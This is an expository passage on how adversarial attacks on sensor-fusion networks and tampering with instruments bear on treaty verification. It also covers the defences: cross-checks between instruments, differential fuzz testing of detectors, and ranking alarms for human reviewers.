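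Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six such networks for self-driving cars through the camera alone and left the lidar data untouched. Lidar contributes more than the camera to these networks' accuracy, so a network that combined the two well should have withstood the attack. A patch on a target object cut its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. For two of the networks, a patch on the road hid objects around it and cut average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a fusion model is as weak as its most vulnerable sensor. Their patches hide objects, but the same argument would also apply to patches that make a network detect objects that aren't there.

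*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the camera is the more vulnerable sensor when a network combines it with radar. Zhou and colleagues tested five such networks, simulating eight kinds of interference with the camera, mostly blur, and three with the radar. Moderate interference with the camera severely reduced performance, while interference with the radar did little harm to object detection. They attribute the difference to the networks' heavy use of the camera's dense data and to the filters that discard doubtful radar points. Their attacks aimed to reduce overall performance and did not try to create a particular object.

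The imbalance could mislead a reviewer, because an alarm from a fused camera and radar system looks like agreement between two sensors but may come almost entirely from the camera. An agency can check for this by blanking out each sensor in turn and recording how much the score changes. Keeping a separate score for each sensor would be simpler, and the voting rules and limits on log-odds already require it.

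An attacker can also exploit what one sensor can't measure. A photograph shows a car's direction much more precisely than its distance, so a lidar object anywhere along the same line of sight seems to match it. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack that uses this gap to make false objects appear. In one example, 20 false lidar points placed 7 metres behind a real car made the software report a vehicle that was not there. Their exact arrangement mattered little as long as they lay along the line of sight. The attack left the camera untouched, and the software matched the camera's image of the real car to the false vehicle.

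Something similar could happen in treaty monitoring when a radio receiver can measure the direction of a transmitter but not its distance. A lawful military radio 40 km away would appear to confirm a forged radar target anywhere in the same direction. The agency should count the radio signal as support only if the transmitter's position is known well enough to exclude other explanations, for example from bearings taken by two receivers.

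### Checking a plant's instruments against each other

Instruments inside a nuclear plant measure different parts of the same physical process, so a false reading can contradict the true ones. Plant operators already collect this data for their own purposes, but inspectors make little use of it, partly because they can't easily tell whether someone has altered it.

In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing in Facility Operations Data*, Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States studied whether machine learning could detect tampering. They developed an algorithm that recognises activities of interest in example plant data, then examined how difficult it would be to conceal those activities by falsifying readings if inspectors had authenticated some of the instruments.

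A simple tank shows why a few trustworthy instruments can protect the rest, and why the same check works against false alarms. Whatever flows in, minus whatever flows out, must equal the change in the tank's contents:

r = inflow − outflow − change in contents

With perfect instruments, r would be 0. If each of the three readings has a typical error of 1 kg, r typically differs from 0 by √3 ≈ 1.7 kg. If an intruder makes the outflow meter read 5 kg too high, to suggest that someone is removing material, r becomes about −5 kg. That is almost three times its typical error, so the inspectors have reason to suspect a false reading. They could not distinguish a false increase of 2 kg from ordinary measurement error.

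If the inspectors haven't authenticated the inflow meter, the intruder can restore the balance by making it read 5 kg too high as well. The records would then show a nonexistent 5 kg passing through the tank, which might itself look like undeclared production. Inspectors should therefore list the sets of false readings an intruder could create, and choose which instruments to authenticate so that each set contradicts an authenticated reading. A real leak or a badly calibrated meter would also unbalance the tank, so inspectors should check the instruments before suspecting a diversion.

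### Testing whether equipment has changed

Cross-checks assume that at least some equipment works as the inspectors left it. This is a serious assumption in arms control, because the inspected state usually handles the equipment before the inspection. Under New START, for example, inspectors who used their own instruments had to send them to the host country 30 days in advance, and the host stored them between uses.

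Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, propose a test that uses only an instrument's inputs and outputs. Before handing the instrument over, the inspectors run it with a secret sequence of random settings, some of them abnormal, and record the outputs. After the inspection they repeat the sequence and compare the results. Tampered software or hardware should respond differently to at least some of the settings. The test may detect changes that comparing the program's files could miss, such as an altered library that the program loads when it runs.

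Radiation measurements vary by chance, so the outputs never match exactly. The test compares two gamma-ray spectra, which count the rays detected in each of 1,024 energy channels:

χ²/ν = (1/1024) × sum over channels of (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

Here p and p′ are the counts in one channel before and after the handover. If the two spectra differ only by chance, the result is close to 1.

The team tried two kinds of tampering with a gamma-ray detector, using 100 random settings for each. In the first, hidden code added 10% to the counts during the hour of the inspection, so that a warhead missing a tenth of its material would pass. The random settings included the time of day, and 38 of the 100 comparisons exceeded the alarm level of 2. In the second, hidden code adjusted the counts towards an expected total, and 70 of the 100 comparisons exceeded the alarm level of 4. Both kinds of tampering hide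 a violation, but the test should also detect code that makes a genuine warhead look like a hoax, because it responds to any change in the output.

The test can itself produce a false alarm. In the second experiment, the first comparison on untampered equipment exceeded the alarm level, perhaps because the detector had just started up. An accusation that the host sabotaged the inspectors' equipment would be about as damaging as an accusation of cheating. The risk also grows with the number of comparisons. If each has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the level by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10% in a hundred comparisons and 63% in a thousand. Raising an alarm only when at least five of every hundred comparisons exceeded the level would have cleared the untampered equipment and still caught both attacks.

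Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Changes in temperature shift the detector's output, so they ran both sequences within a few hours in the same place. A more sophisticated program might act only when it detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, so a test with a harmless caesium source would never trigger it. The method also checks only the instrument, so it can't reveal that somebody placed a misleading object in front of the detector.

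### What a human reviewer adds

An analyst is a useful cross-check when an attack exploits something that people don't perceive. The analyst still sees an empty yard in a photograph with an invisible perturbation, and still hears the original sentence in an altered recording. Analysts help less with radar images, and they don't protect against a good dummy, a forged echo or a copied seismic record.

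The analyst and the software may also be working from the same image. If the screen shows a box labelled "missile launcher, 0.97", the analyst may look for features that fit the label, which is another form of cueing. An agency could ask the analyst to judge the image before seeing the box, and mix in images that raised no alarm. It could also give the analyst evidence the software didn't have, such as the site's history or a picture from another company, which can sometimes help identify even a dummy.

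A car has to brake within a second or so, which leaves no time for human review. Treaty monitoring rarely works that fast, since an agency can take days over a photograph and inspectors may take months to arrive. The danger is greatest when someone removes this delay, for instance if an agreement makes a penalty automatic after a software finding, or a government in a crisis acts on an unchecked alert.

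Reviewers also help after the first successful attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software fix takes days to weeks to develop and only hours to install, whereas training staff takes weeks. How long it takes to discover an attack depends on luck and on how often people make spot checks. False alarms help people discover it sooner, but only if the analyst records why each alarm was wrong in more detail than "software error", so that someone can notice when forty errors came from the same roof.

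The number of alarms is a more common obstacle than speed. Suppose an agency can review 100 alarms a day and an attacker causes 1,000 false ones on the day a real launcher appears. If analysts pick alarms at random, they have about a 10% chance of reviewing the real one.

Different kinds of sensor can improve those odds considerably. Suppose each false alarm comes from an attempt to fool three sensors, with the 0.3 chance of fooling each one from the first example. To be generous to the attacker, assume that all 1,000 alarms come from 1,000 attempts and that the software lists even those that fooled no sensor. About 27 attempts would fool all three sensors and another 189 would fool exactly two. The analysts first review the alarms on which all three sensors agree, then those on which two agree. A real launcher shows up on all three sensors 73% of the time, in which case the analysts would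 certainly reach it. It shows up on exactly two 24% of the time, in which case they would reach it about two times in five. Overall they would have an 82% chance of finding it on the first day.

The ranking stops helping if the attacker's objects show up on every sensor, because the real launcher then ranks no higher than they do. But a thousand metal-skinned, heated dummies would cost far more than a thousand printed pictures, and the state would have to put them where satellites could photograph them.
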